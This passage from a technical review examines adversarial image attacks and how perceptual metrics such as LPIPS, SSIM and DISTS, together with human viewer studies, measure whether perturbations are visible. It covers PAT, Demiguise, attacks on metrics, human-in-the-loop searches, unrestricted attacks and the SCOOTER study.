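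The largest change usually still reaches ε. The researchers think the rule improves the scores because fewer values reach this limit. Across seven attacks at 16/255, the rule lowered LPIPS by an average of 17.1 per cent, and the attacks succeeded about as often or slightly more often.

They also compared two of the resulting attacks with three that use perceptual or spatial priors. PS Attack uses a map of just-noticeable differences, CAME uses maps of the image regions that matter to the networks, and TESSER smooths the perturbation's frequencies. The table gives scores at a success rate of about 63 per cent. NIQE estimates how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original. Lower is better for both scores.

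| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with the new update rule | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with the new update rule | 0.042 | 4.83 |

MDCSMEF and OPS are strong transfer attacks that use no perceptual prior. Much of OPS's lead probably comes from its strength as an attack, since the update rule lowered its LPIPS by only 12 per cent in the earlier test at 16/255. This supports the paper's first argument more than its second. The comparison also left out PerC-AL and SSAH, which were designed for attackers with access to the network.

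None of these scores was part of the loss, so they are stronger evidence than a low score on an attack's own metric, but they still don't measure what people see. Dai and colleagues say that none of their metrics matches human perception exactly, and they name studies with human subjects as the next step.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reaches a similar result with an even simpler rule. An L1 budget limits the total size of all changes, and attacks under it tend to make large changes to a few values. The study also caps each change. With its ImageNet budget of 20, an attack could change 20 values by the full range of the scale, or 1,275 values by 4/255 each.

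The cap barely reduced the success rates of three existing attacks. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset without adversarial training, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95 per cent of the original success rate, with a median of 97 per cent. The median reduction in the largest change was 80 per cent. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's median LPIPS distance by 68 per cent and its DISTS distance by 62 per cent, although the attacks hadn't optimised either metric. The researchers claim that the cap lowers the measured distance, but not that it makes the changes invisible to people.

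An attack has to apply the cap during its search. One attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.8 per cent when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations to 16/255. It reached 91.9 per cent when they applied the same cap at every step, because the attack could then compensate by changing other pixels. The 2018 results for JSMA suggest that spreading a perturbation more thinly may also make it easier for compression to remove.

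Networks trained to resist adversarial examples varied much more. For one of them, trained against L∞ perturbations, no cap was useful against the strongest attack tested, because even the tightest cap that preserved 95 per cent of the attack's success let it change any value by the full range.

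## Learned image distances as attack budgets, and their blind spots

Most of the attacks above used LPIPS only to evaluate finished images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used it to limit the perturbation, both when attacking classifiers and when training them to resist attacks.

### The set of all imperceptible changes

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually design defences for a narrow threat model, such as a limit on the L∞ norm of the change, and these defences may fail against other kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to resist L∞ perturbations on ImageNet-100, a subset with a tenth of ImageNet's classes. It classified 55.7 per cent of images correctly under an L∞ attack, but 4.6 per cent under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

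An ideal threat model would contain every change that people can't see and no others. If d* is the true perceptual distance between two images and ε* is the distance at which people start to notice a difference, it consists of all images x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*. The threshold may differ from one image to another. Nobody has a formula for d*, so the researchers substituted LPIPS and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. An adversarial example x̃, made from an image x with the correct label y, has to satisfy

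$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here, f is the classifier, and φ(x) is a single list of the activations a network produces for x, scaled as in LPIPS. This network can be the classifier under attack or a separate one, such as AlexNet.

Unlike standard LPIPS, their distance leaves out the learned channel weights and takes the square root of the sum. In the earlier two-channel example, the LPIPS distance of 0.08 becomes 0.28. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 0.25 before the square root, and even that figure isn't comparable with published LPIPS scores because it omits the weights.

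### Two attacks under an LPIPS budget

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) adapts Mądry and colleagues' attack. With a pixel norm, the program can read the best small step directly from the gradient. With LPIPS, it also has to know how far each pixel change would move the activations. The program approximates this with a matrix J, which holds the slope of every activation with respect to every pixel value, and looks for the step δ that solves

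$$\max_\delta\; (\nabla L)^\top \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert J\delta\rVert_2 \le \eta$$

where L is the attack loss and η is the step size. The solution points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing the first moves the activations twice as far as changing the second by the same amount. If the attack loss has the same slope for both, the best step changes the second pixel four times as much as the first. For the same movement in the activations, this step raises the loss by 25 per cent more than changing both pixels equally. Watson's visibility thresholds have a similar effect, because a change counts for less where people are less sensitive to it.

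For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ has almost 23 billion entries. To avoid computing them all, the program uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the solution by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the program brings it back with another approximate method.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead:

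$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,\tilde x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

L is the highest score the classifier gives any wrong label, minus the score for the correct one. The second term is a hinge like the one in Qin and colleagues' audio attack, so it is zero when the distance is within the budget. The program adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial example within the budget.

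LPA finds adversarial examples within the budget more effectively than PPGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5 for both attacks, a network trained to resist L2 perturbations kept 6.3 per cent accuracy under PPGD and 0.3 per cent under LPA.

### Comparing LPIPS with viewers

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested how well LPIPS predicts which adversarial changes people notice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared original and attacked photographs in the same-or-different test that Richard Zhang and colleagues had used to check LPIPS. The altered images came from seven attacks, each at three strengths: L∞, L2, StAdv, a recolouring attack, one that alters JPEG coefficients, PPGD and LPA. The workers made 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. They called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different.

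The researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different for each of the 21 combinations of attack and strength. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even an untrained network gave a higher correlation than the L2 norm.

This correlation is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of different kinds of attack. It is weaker evidence about single images, because it uses group averages. Suppose a group contains two images with the same LPIPS distance, and everyone notices the change in one while no one notices the change in the other. The group's average detection rate of 50 per cent may fit the trend perfectly, even though the distance doesn't predict whether people will notice the change in either image.

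### Training within the budget

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is Mądry and colleagues' defence with LPIPS in place of the pixel norm. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big]$$

where J is now the training loss and 𝔼 is the average over the training images. The program needs new adversarial examples at every step, so it makes them with a faster version of LPA that skips the search for λ and the final correction. Some of these examples exceed the budget, which matters less in training than in a test.

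The distance can be computed with a fixed AlexNet or with the network being trained, in which case it changes as the network learns. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100. In the "all five" column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the L∞, L2, StAdv, recolouring and JPEG attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | StAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
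| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT more than doubled the accuracy against all five attacks, though it used none of them in training. The researchers attribute this to LPIPS assigning similar distances to the five kinds of change when they are about equally visible. Pixel norms assign them very different distances, so an L∞ budget large enough to include displaced edges would also allow heavy noise.

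Accuracy on unaltered images was 13 to 17 points lower than with normal training. Training against L2 perturbations lowered it nearly as much and protected less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 94.8 per cent with normal training, 82.4 per cent for the version with its own distance, and 71.6 per cent for the AlexNet version.

A stronger baseline on CIFAR-10 was a network trained at every step on the worst of four attacks. It correctly classified 84.0 per cent of unaltered images, and 21.4 per cent of images under all four attacks. PAT reached 21.9 per cent on the second measure in a quarter of the training time when the network being trained also measured the perceptual distance. L∞ training is still better for a defender who knows that only L∞ attacks will occur, since it gave 49.0 per cent accuracy against them, compared with about 30 per cent for PAT.

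The last column of the table shows that LPA defeated both PAT networks on nearly every image, so although they resisted five familiar attacks, they don't resist every attack within an LPIPS budget. One possible reason is that the fast version of LPA used in training finds weaker examples than the full attack.

### Demiguise

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, used LPIPS as a penalty with no fixed budget. Their main version is Carlini and Wagner's attack with a different distance:

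$$\min_{x'}\; \lambda\, D(x,x') + f(x')$$

D is the standard weighted LPIPS, computed with VGG, and f is the attack loss. The attack adjusts u, which can take any value, and sets x′ = ½(tanh u + 1) to keep the pixel values valid. (The paper misplaces the bracket in this formula.) The researchers also added LPIPS to transfer attacks and to attacks that use only a network's answers, and report increases of up to 50 per cent in success on networks the attack had no access to.

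They compared the main version with two that used PSNR or SSIM as the distance instead. All three fooled the network every time. In the example images, the PSNR version left obvious noise, and the SSIM version left noise along all four edges. One likely reason is that pixels near the edge belong to fewer of SSIM's windows. If every 11-by-11 window must fit inside the image, a central pixel counts in 121 windows and a corner pixel in only one, so changing a corner pixel has very little effect on the SSIM distance.

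The LPIPS version made much larger changes to pixel values, but the researchers found them imperceptible in their examples. Some of these changes resembled a shift in lighting or contrast, possibly because LPIPS's scaling step removes any change that multiplies all the activations at a position by the same factor.

The perturbations also had content that the classifiers could recognise. When Yajie Wang and colleagues passed the perturbation alone through a classifier, it received the label of either the original or the adversarial example in 73 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 36 to 48 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

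### Average agreement and the images an attack finds

Researchers validate a metric by checking how often it matches human judgements on a sample of distortions, mostly ordinary ones such as blur, noise and compression. An attack's optimiser instead searches for an image that fools the classifier and has a small distance from the original. If the metric assigns a small distance to some visible changes, the search may end at one of them. A metric can therefore match human judgements on average but still be wrong about the images that an attack finds.

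Suppose a metric is badly wrong on one image in a million. A test on 10,000 random images has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an image, but an optimiser can follow the metric's gradient towards one.

This argument shows that ordinary validation is not enough, but it doesn't show that the errors exist or that attacks reach them. For some metrics, there is already evidence that an optimiser can find such errors. Examples are the noise around the edges of the SSIM pictures and the grid patterns that appeared when Czolbe and colleagues trained networks with LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues' study partly addresses the objection, because six of its 21 groups came from attacks that searched under an LPIPS budget. But it compared averages across groups, which could hide individual images that the metric got wrong.

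If a metric underestimates a visible change, an attack can stay within its budget and still produce an image that people notice. If the metric overestimates an invisible change, the budget excludes a perturbation that people would have missed. This second error matters more for a defence trained within the budget than for an attacker, who can usually find another perturbation.

### Invisible changes with large distances

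Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, looked for overestimates in the forced-choice data that Richard Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 sets in which all five people had chosen the same damaged version as closer to the original. For each metric, they then perturbed the version that it scored as closer until the other version had the smaller distance. With s_c as the distance of the version under attack and s_o as the distance of the other, their gradient attack maximised

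$$J = \left(\frac{s_o}{s_o+s_c}-1\right)^2$$

For example, if s_c is 0.2 and s_o is 0.4, the fraction is 0.67 and J is 0.11. The ranking reverses when s_c rises above 0.4, which takes the fraction below 0.5 and J above 0.25.

A projected-gradient attack could change each pixel value by at most about 4 of 255 levels. Another attack could change only one pixel in each 64-by-64 image. The table shows how often these attacks reversed rankings that had matched the human choice. The typical change is the root-mean-square difference in pixel levels for the projected-gradient attack.

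| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by gradient attack | Typical change | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 1.9 | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 1.8 | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 1.3 | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 1.0 | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 2.6 | 67% |

The L2 norm is a useful baseline because a small perturbation can't change an L2 distance by much. Its reversals must therefore come from sets where the two distances were already close. LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did, but the gradient attack reversed it more than three times as often. The two LPIPS distances in these sets differed by 0.169 on average with AlexNet, so very small pixel changes can evidently have a large effect on LPIPS. DISTS held up well against the gradient attack but not against changes to a single pixel.

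Ghildyal and Liu judged whether the changes were invisible by measuring their size and by looking at the images themselves. This is fairly convincing for the gradient attack, which changed pixels by only a level or two on average, but less so for the one-pixel attack, because a bright dot in a plain sky can be easy to see.

These results mean that an LPIPS budget excludes some changes that people probably can't see. They don't directly show that visible attacks can fit within the budget, but a search in the opposite direction might find some by adding a faint perturbation to a visibly damaged image to reduce its LPIPS distance from the original.

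### Quality models with human screening

A no-reference quality model estimates how good an image looks without comparing it with an original. In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, attacked four of these models and used viewers to check which changes were visible. Their program maximises

$$-D(x,x_0) + \lambda\,\big(q(x)-q_0\big)^2$$

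where x₀ is the starting image, q(x) is the model's quality estimate and q₀ is the average rating that people gave the starting image. D was the L∞ norm, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS, with the sign arranged so that a larger D means a greater difference.

A larger λ allows more distortion in return for a larger error in the quality estimate. The researchers made a series of images with different values of λ and showed people each one alongside the original. They then chose the image with the largest change in predicted quality from those that people failed to distinguish from the original in at least 75 per cent of trials. This standard is looser than requiring performance at chance, because people could notice the change in up to a quarter of trials.

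Weixia Zhang and colleagues had people make the final choice because they didn't trust any metric to set the limit. Two images at the same distance from the original can differ drastically in quality, and the right cut-off varies from image to image. Even models designed to predict just-noticeable differences had been tested only on simple perturbations. They also couldn't assume that a smaller λ always made the distortion harder to see, so they had to check each image instead of using a standard method that raises or lowers the strength step by step.

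The attack succeeded against all four quality models. An image that fooled one model didn't fool the others, which suggests each has its own weaknesses. Combining several models might therefore make the attack harder, although an attacker could include all of them in the objective.

The researchers also dropped the distance term and altered images only to raise the predicted quality. The altered images scored higher despite having annoying distortions. This clearly shows that a quality model can misjudge visible damage, but the models tested don't use the original image. LPIPS always compares an image with its original, so it may fail in different cases.

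### Hardening the metric

One response to the objection is to build metrics that are harder to disturb with small perturbations. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many randomly transformed copies of the two images. A perturbation tuned to one arrangement of pixels may have little effect on this average, much as an audio perturbation tuned to one waveform fails in a room with echoes. Averaging over 20 transformed copies takes about 20 times as long as using one.

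ST-LPIPS, by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network's architecture so that small shifts of the image affect the distance less. They tested it and other metrics on images perturbed to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. The spatial attack StAdv alone reversed the LPIPS ranking on 4,658 image sets. They discarded the sets with larger pixel changes and any that looked suspicious, and used the remaining 2,726 for the test. In a harder version, they added 20 steps of the projected-gradient attack.

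| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by StAdv | Reversed by StAdv and gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 77% | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 26% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 85% | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| Czolbe and colleagues' Watson loss | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| E-LPIPS | 90% | 21% | 33% |
| ST-LPIPS with AlexNet | 91% | 4% | 13% |
| ST-LPIPS with VGG | 91% | 4% | 23% |

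ST-LPIPS gained the most. Its AlexNet version was about as hard to reverse as the L2 norm but agreed with human judgments far more often. E-LPIPS, which averages over transformations, did better than LPIPS with VGG against the combined attack but worse against StAdv alone, so the averaging gave no general protection.

These figures probably overstate the robustness of both hardened metrics. The perturbations targeted ordinary LPIPS, and an attacker who can compute gradients through ST-LPIPS would attack it directly, as the adaptive attack did with Dompteur.

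R-LPIPS instead applies adversarial training to the metric, fitting its weights on perturbed images. This can help against perturbations like those used in training, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger or different ones.

LipSim aims for a guarantee. It uses a network whose layers can never enlarge the distance between two inputs, a property that mathematicians call 1-Lipschitz. If g is such a network and δ is a perturbation, then

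$$\Big|\,\lVert g(x)-g(y+\delta)\rVert_2 - \lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert_2\,\Big| \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

If two damaged versions of an image have distances of 1.0 and 1.5 from the original, no perturbation of the closer version with an L2 norm below 0.5 can reverse their order. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, changing every value by one level gives a norm of 0.43, so this guarantee covers only very faint changes. It also offers little protection against displaced edges, which can have a large L2 norm and still be hard to see.

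The guarantee also has a weakness as a basis for an attack budget, because it sets no lower limit on the distance for a visible change. It only limits how much distance a small change can produce, which reduces overestimates. A network that gives every image the same output would satisfy the inequality and score every visible change as zero. A hardened metric still has to match human judgments, and the restriction on its layers makes that harder because the network can't respond strongly to a small but conspicuous flaw.

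### Reading an LPIPS score

An LPIPS score is easier to interpret alongside scores for familiar changes to the same images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) provides this comparison for an attack that alters an image so that a model answering questions about it gives the same answer with a misleading level of confidence. The attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

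| Change to the image | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG copy at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Confidence attack | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, resized to fit | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS score of 0.067 is slightly below the score for a crop that few people would notice, but 11 times the score for a nearly lossless JPEG copy. These comparisons suggest different conclusions because LPIPS responds to displacement as well as noise. The crop shifts every edge slightly but adds no noise, while the attack adds a pattern, so their similar scores don't mean that people would notice them equally often.

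Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but do not claim it is invisible, because people can see it in a minority of the images if they look closely. The worst cases can also be far above the average. For one attacked model, LPIPS averaged 0.074 on one set of questions but reached a maximum of 0.385.

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered generated images so that detectors mistook them for real photographs. They used LPIPS and SSIM to assess how visible their changes were compared with JPEG compression, blur and noise. The JPEG images had significant artefacts but still had lower LPIPS scores than the attacked images, which is another reason for caution about LPIPS.

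With changes of up to 3/255 per value, the two versions of the attack had LPIPS scores of about 0.24 and 0.38, and both had an SSIM of about 0.96. These LPIPS scores are several times the confidence attack's average, even though the limit on pixel changes was less than half as large. By SSIM, however, this attack's images are closer to the originals than the confidence attack's are. The two studies used different images and may have used different versions of LPIPS, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

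The version that scored 0.38 increases the LPIPS distance between an image and a reconstruction of it. Its gradients therefore pass through an LPIPS network, which may have led it to changes whose visibility LPIPS overestimates. Demchenko and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that people notice this version more easily. They may be right, but the nearly identical SSIM scores don't support that interpretation, and Ghildyal and Liu's results show that faint perturbations can raise LPIPS sharply. Showing the attacked images and the JPEG copies to the same viewers would reveal whether LPIPS had overestimated the attack, underestimated the compression damage, or both.

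## What people notice in adversarial images

Researchers have called adversarial images imperceptible based on very different tests. In some studies, viewers can't tell the altered image from the original when shown both. In others, viewers see only the altered image and don't suspect that anyone has changed it, or they accept it as a natural photograph. Sometimes the evidence is only that people still give the image its original label. An attack can pass one of these tests without passing the others, so each claim needs its own experiment.

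### Four claims and how to test them

To test whether people can tell an adversarial image from the original side by side, an experimenter can show viewers both images and make them choose which one was altered. The attack passes if viewers do no better than chance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* used a same-or-different test, which was a little easier for attacks to pass because viewers never saw both images at once.

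Testing whether altered images look suspicious requires mixing them with genuine ones and showing each viewer only one version of any picture. Viewers say whether they think each image has been altered. They also flag some genuine images, so the attack passes if they flag altered images no more often than genuine ones.

An experimenter might test naturalness by asking viewers which of two images looks more like a real photograph, preferably without telling them that the study is about alterations. The experimenter can test whether an altered image keeps its label by asking viewers what it shows and comparing their answers with those for the original.

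The table gives the likely results for five altered images.

| Altered image | Matches the original side by side | Raises no suspicion alone | Looks natural | Keeps its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with only the lowest bit of each value changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red car recoloured a believable blue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a car with a strong colour filter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
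| Car on a bright blue road | No | No | No | Yes |
| Handwritten 1 with an extra stroke that makes it a 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* includes a picture of a car and a blue road. A classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish, although people can still easily see the car.

An image that passes the side-by-side test should do as well as its original on the other tests, but no better. For example, a photograph taken in strange light may look suspicious even unaltered. Results can also differ between tests for sound. Qin and colleagues' listeners reported noise in masked recordings about as often as in clean ones, but they often picked out the original when they heard both.

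### Pixel norms and just-noticeable changes

In a 2018 study, Sharif and colleagues tested how people categorize altered images that are equally far from an original in the L0, L2 or L∞ norm. They found that people could put two equally distant images in different categories. Sen and colleagues pointed out that this study used thumbnails of digits and small photographs. In a normal-sized image, people notice a change well before it alters what they think the image shows. The result also applied only to those three norms and the distances tested.

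Sen and colleagues designed their own experiment to test every pixel norm at once, without having to know where the limit of visibility lies. If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be at the same distance from it. They used perturbations that change s values by the same amount a, up or down, so that

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two perturbations with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. If they don't, no norm of this kind can correctly measure how noticeable a perturbation is.

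The researchers recruited 68 online workers, who each completed 34 trials with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Thirty trials covered ten kinds of perturbation on each photograph, including two from standard attacks. In the other four, heavy noise suddenly appeared at the twentieth step, and the researchers kept results only from the 42 people who stopped within two steps of it every time. The table shows some of the median changes, in levels out of 255, at which these people noticed a difference.

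| Photograph | Values altered | Number of values | Median change when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red channel of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red channel around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red channel of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All channels of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 |

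The first four rows are inconsistent with every norm with p above zero, because the number of altered values is the same but the thresholds differ by almost a factor of two. The last two rows are also inconsistent with the norms, because people noticed the square sooner than an equal change to the whole image, although altering more values should make a change noticeable sooner. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda. Many participants never noticed a change to the red channel of a single pixel, even at 128 levels.

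SSIM and the distance between network features also failed as exact measures of visibility in the experiment. The result for network features is only weak evidence about LPIPS. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, while LPIPS compares several layers, often of a different network. The two standard attacks had also targeted Inception V3, and an attack can be expected to change its target's features a lot, whether or not people see anything. When people just noticed a change to the macaw, the median feature distance was 13.6 for one of the attacks and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

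Of the measures Sen and colleagues tested, the pixel norm with p = 3 came closest to giving the same score to all the just-noticeably altered versions of a photograph. They ranked the measures by the spread of these scores, after dividing each score by the distance between the photograph and a black image. This division makes norms comparable, but it is a rather arbitrary way to compare a norm with SSIM, so the ranking is weak evidence that the 3-norm is better. The study also used only three photographs. Participants began with the original and watched it change, so the results apply to viewers who can compare an image with its original, as the researchers acknowledge.

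### Human choices inside the attack

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, replaced the distance measure with a person's judgment of similarity. Their program generates a group of altered images and hides any that the classifier still labels correctly. The person picks the few that look most like the original, and the program generates the next group around those picks. The program needs only the classifier's label for each image, not gradients.

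The search method, called CMA-ES, draws each group from a bell-shaped distribution over possible images. With K picks x₁ to x_K, the centre of the next distribution is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, x_i$$

where the weights w add up to 1. The program also changes the shape of the distribution so that it generates more candidates in directions that have led to good picks. An ordinary version of the search would use a norm to choose the best candidates. A person can do this job because the method only needs to know which candidates are best, and people are better at choosing between images than at giving them numerical distances.

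To check whether the result depended on who made the choices, Salamati and colleagues showed ten traffic signs and small photographs to 20 students and researchers. Each original came with up to 20 altered versions, and participants picked the five closest to it. A participant's picks differed from the group's average by 0.73 choices out of five, while the five closest by the L1 norm differed from it by 1.18.

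Salamati and colleagues correctly conclude that people agree with one another and differ from the norm, but the norm did nearly as well as another person would have. People may also have agreed partly because they had fewer versions to choose from after the researchers removed those that the classifier labelled correctly. Two people picking at random from 20 versions would share 1.25 images on average, but with eight versions they would share about three.

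The attack takes a lot of human effort when it changes individual pixels. In one trial, a person had to choose two of four images 180 times. A simpler version only darkens the red, green and blue channels of the whole image, so it has three numbers to adjust. Three rounds of picking five of 20 images were enough. The researchers thought the results looked better than those of the same search with the L1 norm, but they didn't ask other viewers to compare the two.

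They also attacked networks trained to resist changes to handwritten digits up to a limit ε. With ε at 0.1, the gradient-sign attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time and the human-guided search 73.3 per cent, but only the gradient-sign attack had to stay within ε. An image from the search counted as a success if people could still read the digit correctly. This shows that the images kept their labels, but in the paper's introduction they call the images "perceptually indistinguishable", which is a much stronger claim.

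Perturbations may also affect how people label images. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues looked for perturbations that mislead both people and machines, testing viewers who saw the images only briefly.

### Unrestricted attacks

An unrestricted attack has no limit on the distance between the altered image and the original. It makes changes that should leave the image looking natural, such as giving an umbrella a different colour.

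The colour attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, called cAdv, uses a network C that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness of each pixel, x_L, some colour hints h and a map m of where the hints apply. The attack searches for hints and locations that make the classifier give the wrong answer:

$$\min_{h,\,m}\; \ell\big(C(x_L,\,h,\,m)\big)$$

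Here ℓ is the attack loss. The formula contains no distance D. The image stays believable because C learned from photographs to produce plausible colours that follow the outlines of objects. An attacker can alter the weights of C instead of the hints, which makes the search easier but produces unrealistic colours such as the blue road.

People are more likely to notice a changed colour on a road, which is nearly always grey, than on an umbrella, which could be many colours. The program divides the image into eight groups of similar colours and uses the colourisation network's output to estimate how predictable each group is. It then takes its starting hints from the original colours of the most predictable groups, so that large changes tend to occur elsewhere. Fifty hints from four groups worked best. With 500 hints, the colours often became unrealistic, because it was hard to match the hints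 and fool the classifier at the same time.

The paper's texture attack, tAdv, adds texture from another image using a variant of the style loss from style transfer. People can clearly see the change if the texture comes from a random image. The results looked most natural when the texture came from an image of the target class whose features were already close to those of the original. The attack also stops after a few steps, since more would make the photograph look like a painting.

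In the paper's viewer study, 598 online workers compared altered images with originals in pairs shown for three seconds. They preferred the altered image 47.6 per cent of the time for one attack and 43.3 per cent for the other, close to the ideal of 50 per cent, which would mean no overall preference. This is good evidence that the altered images look natural at a glance, but not that people missed the changes.

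Later attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffAttack adds a signal based on projected gradient descent during these steps to push the image towards a wrong label. ACA converts the original into a compact code, alters the code and generates a new image from it. AdvPP draws images at random from a probability distribution that combines two requirements:

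$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x)$$

The first factor is high when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second comes from a generative model and is high when the image has the same content as the original. An image has to score reasonably well on both to be likely.

### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks, each from a different paper. They recruited people online for a separate experiment on each attack and kept the results of 346 participants. Three of the attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) generate images with diffusion models, and the other three change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, NCF recolours each part using colours typical of real scenes, and cAdv works as described above.

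Participants first took a colour-vision test and had to identify the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each person then rated 50 genuine photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further images served as attention checks. The experiments produced 34,600 ratings, half of them for genuine photographs. Participants saw both versions of a picture only by chance, so the experiments tested whether an image raises suspicion on its own. The test was demanding because participants knew that some images were modified and had just practised finding them.

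An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of images look equally real, because a small study may simply miss the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the ratings differ by more than a fixed margin unless the data show otherwise. With Δ as the average rating of the genuine photographs minus that of the altered images, an attack passes only if the data rule out values of Δ outside the range

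$$-0.2 \le \Delta \le 0.2$$

To choose the margin, the researchers drew millions of random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. In the experiment with the most varied results, the groups' average rating of genuine photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. A difference of up to 0.2 could therefore be due to who happened to take part.

All six attacks failed. The table also shows how often each attack fooled the classifier and how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the attack's images as modified.

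| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, genuine | Difference | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

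A failed equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, but these differences are more than five times the margin, and the p-values were so close to 1 that a test in the opposite direction would be highly significant. People would presumably notice the changes in a side-by-side test too, since they could pick out many of the altered images without seeing the originals.

AdvPP's images came closest to passing as genuine photographs. The method sharpens edges slightly and deforms parts of the background. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also gave genuine photographs lower ratings and took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19, which suggests that they found the task harder. But AdvPP fooled the classifier on only about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. AdvPP may have succeeded mostly on photographs that needed little alteration, so its better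 rating doesn't show that its changes would be less visible than those of other methods at the same success rate.

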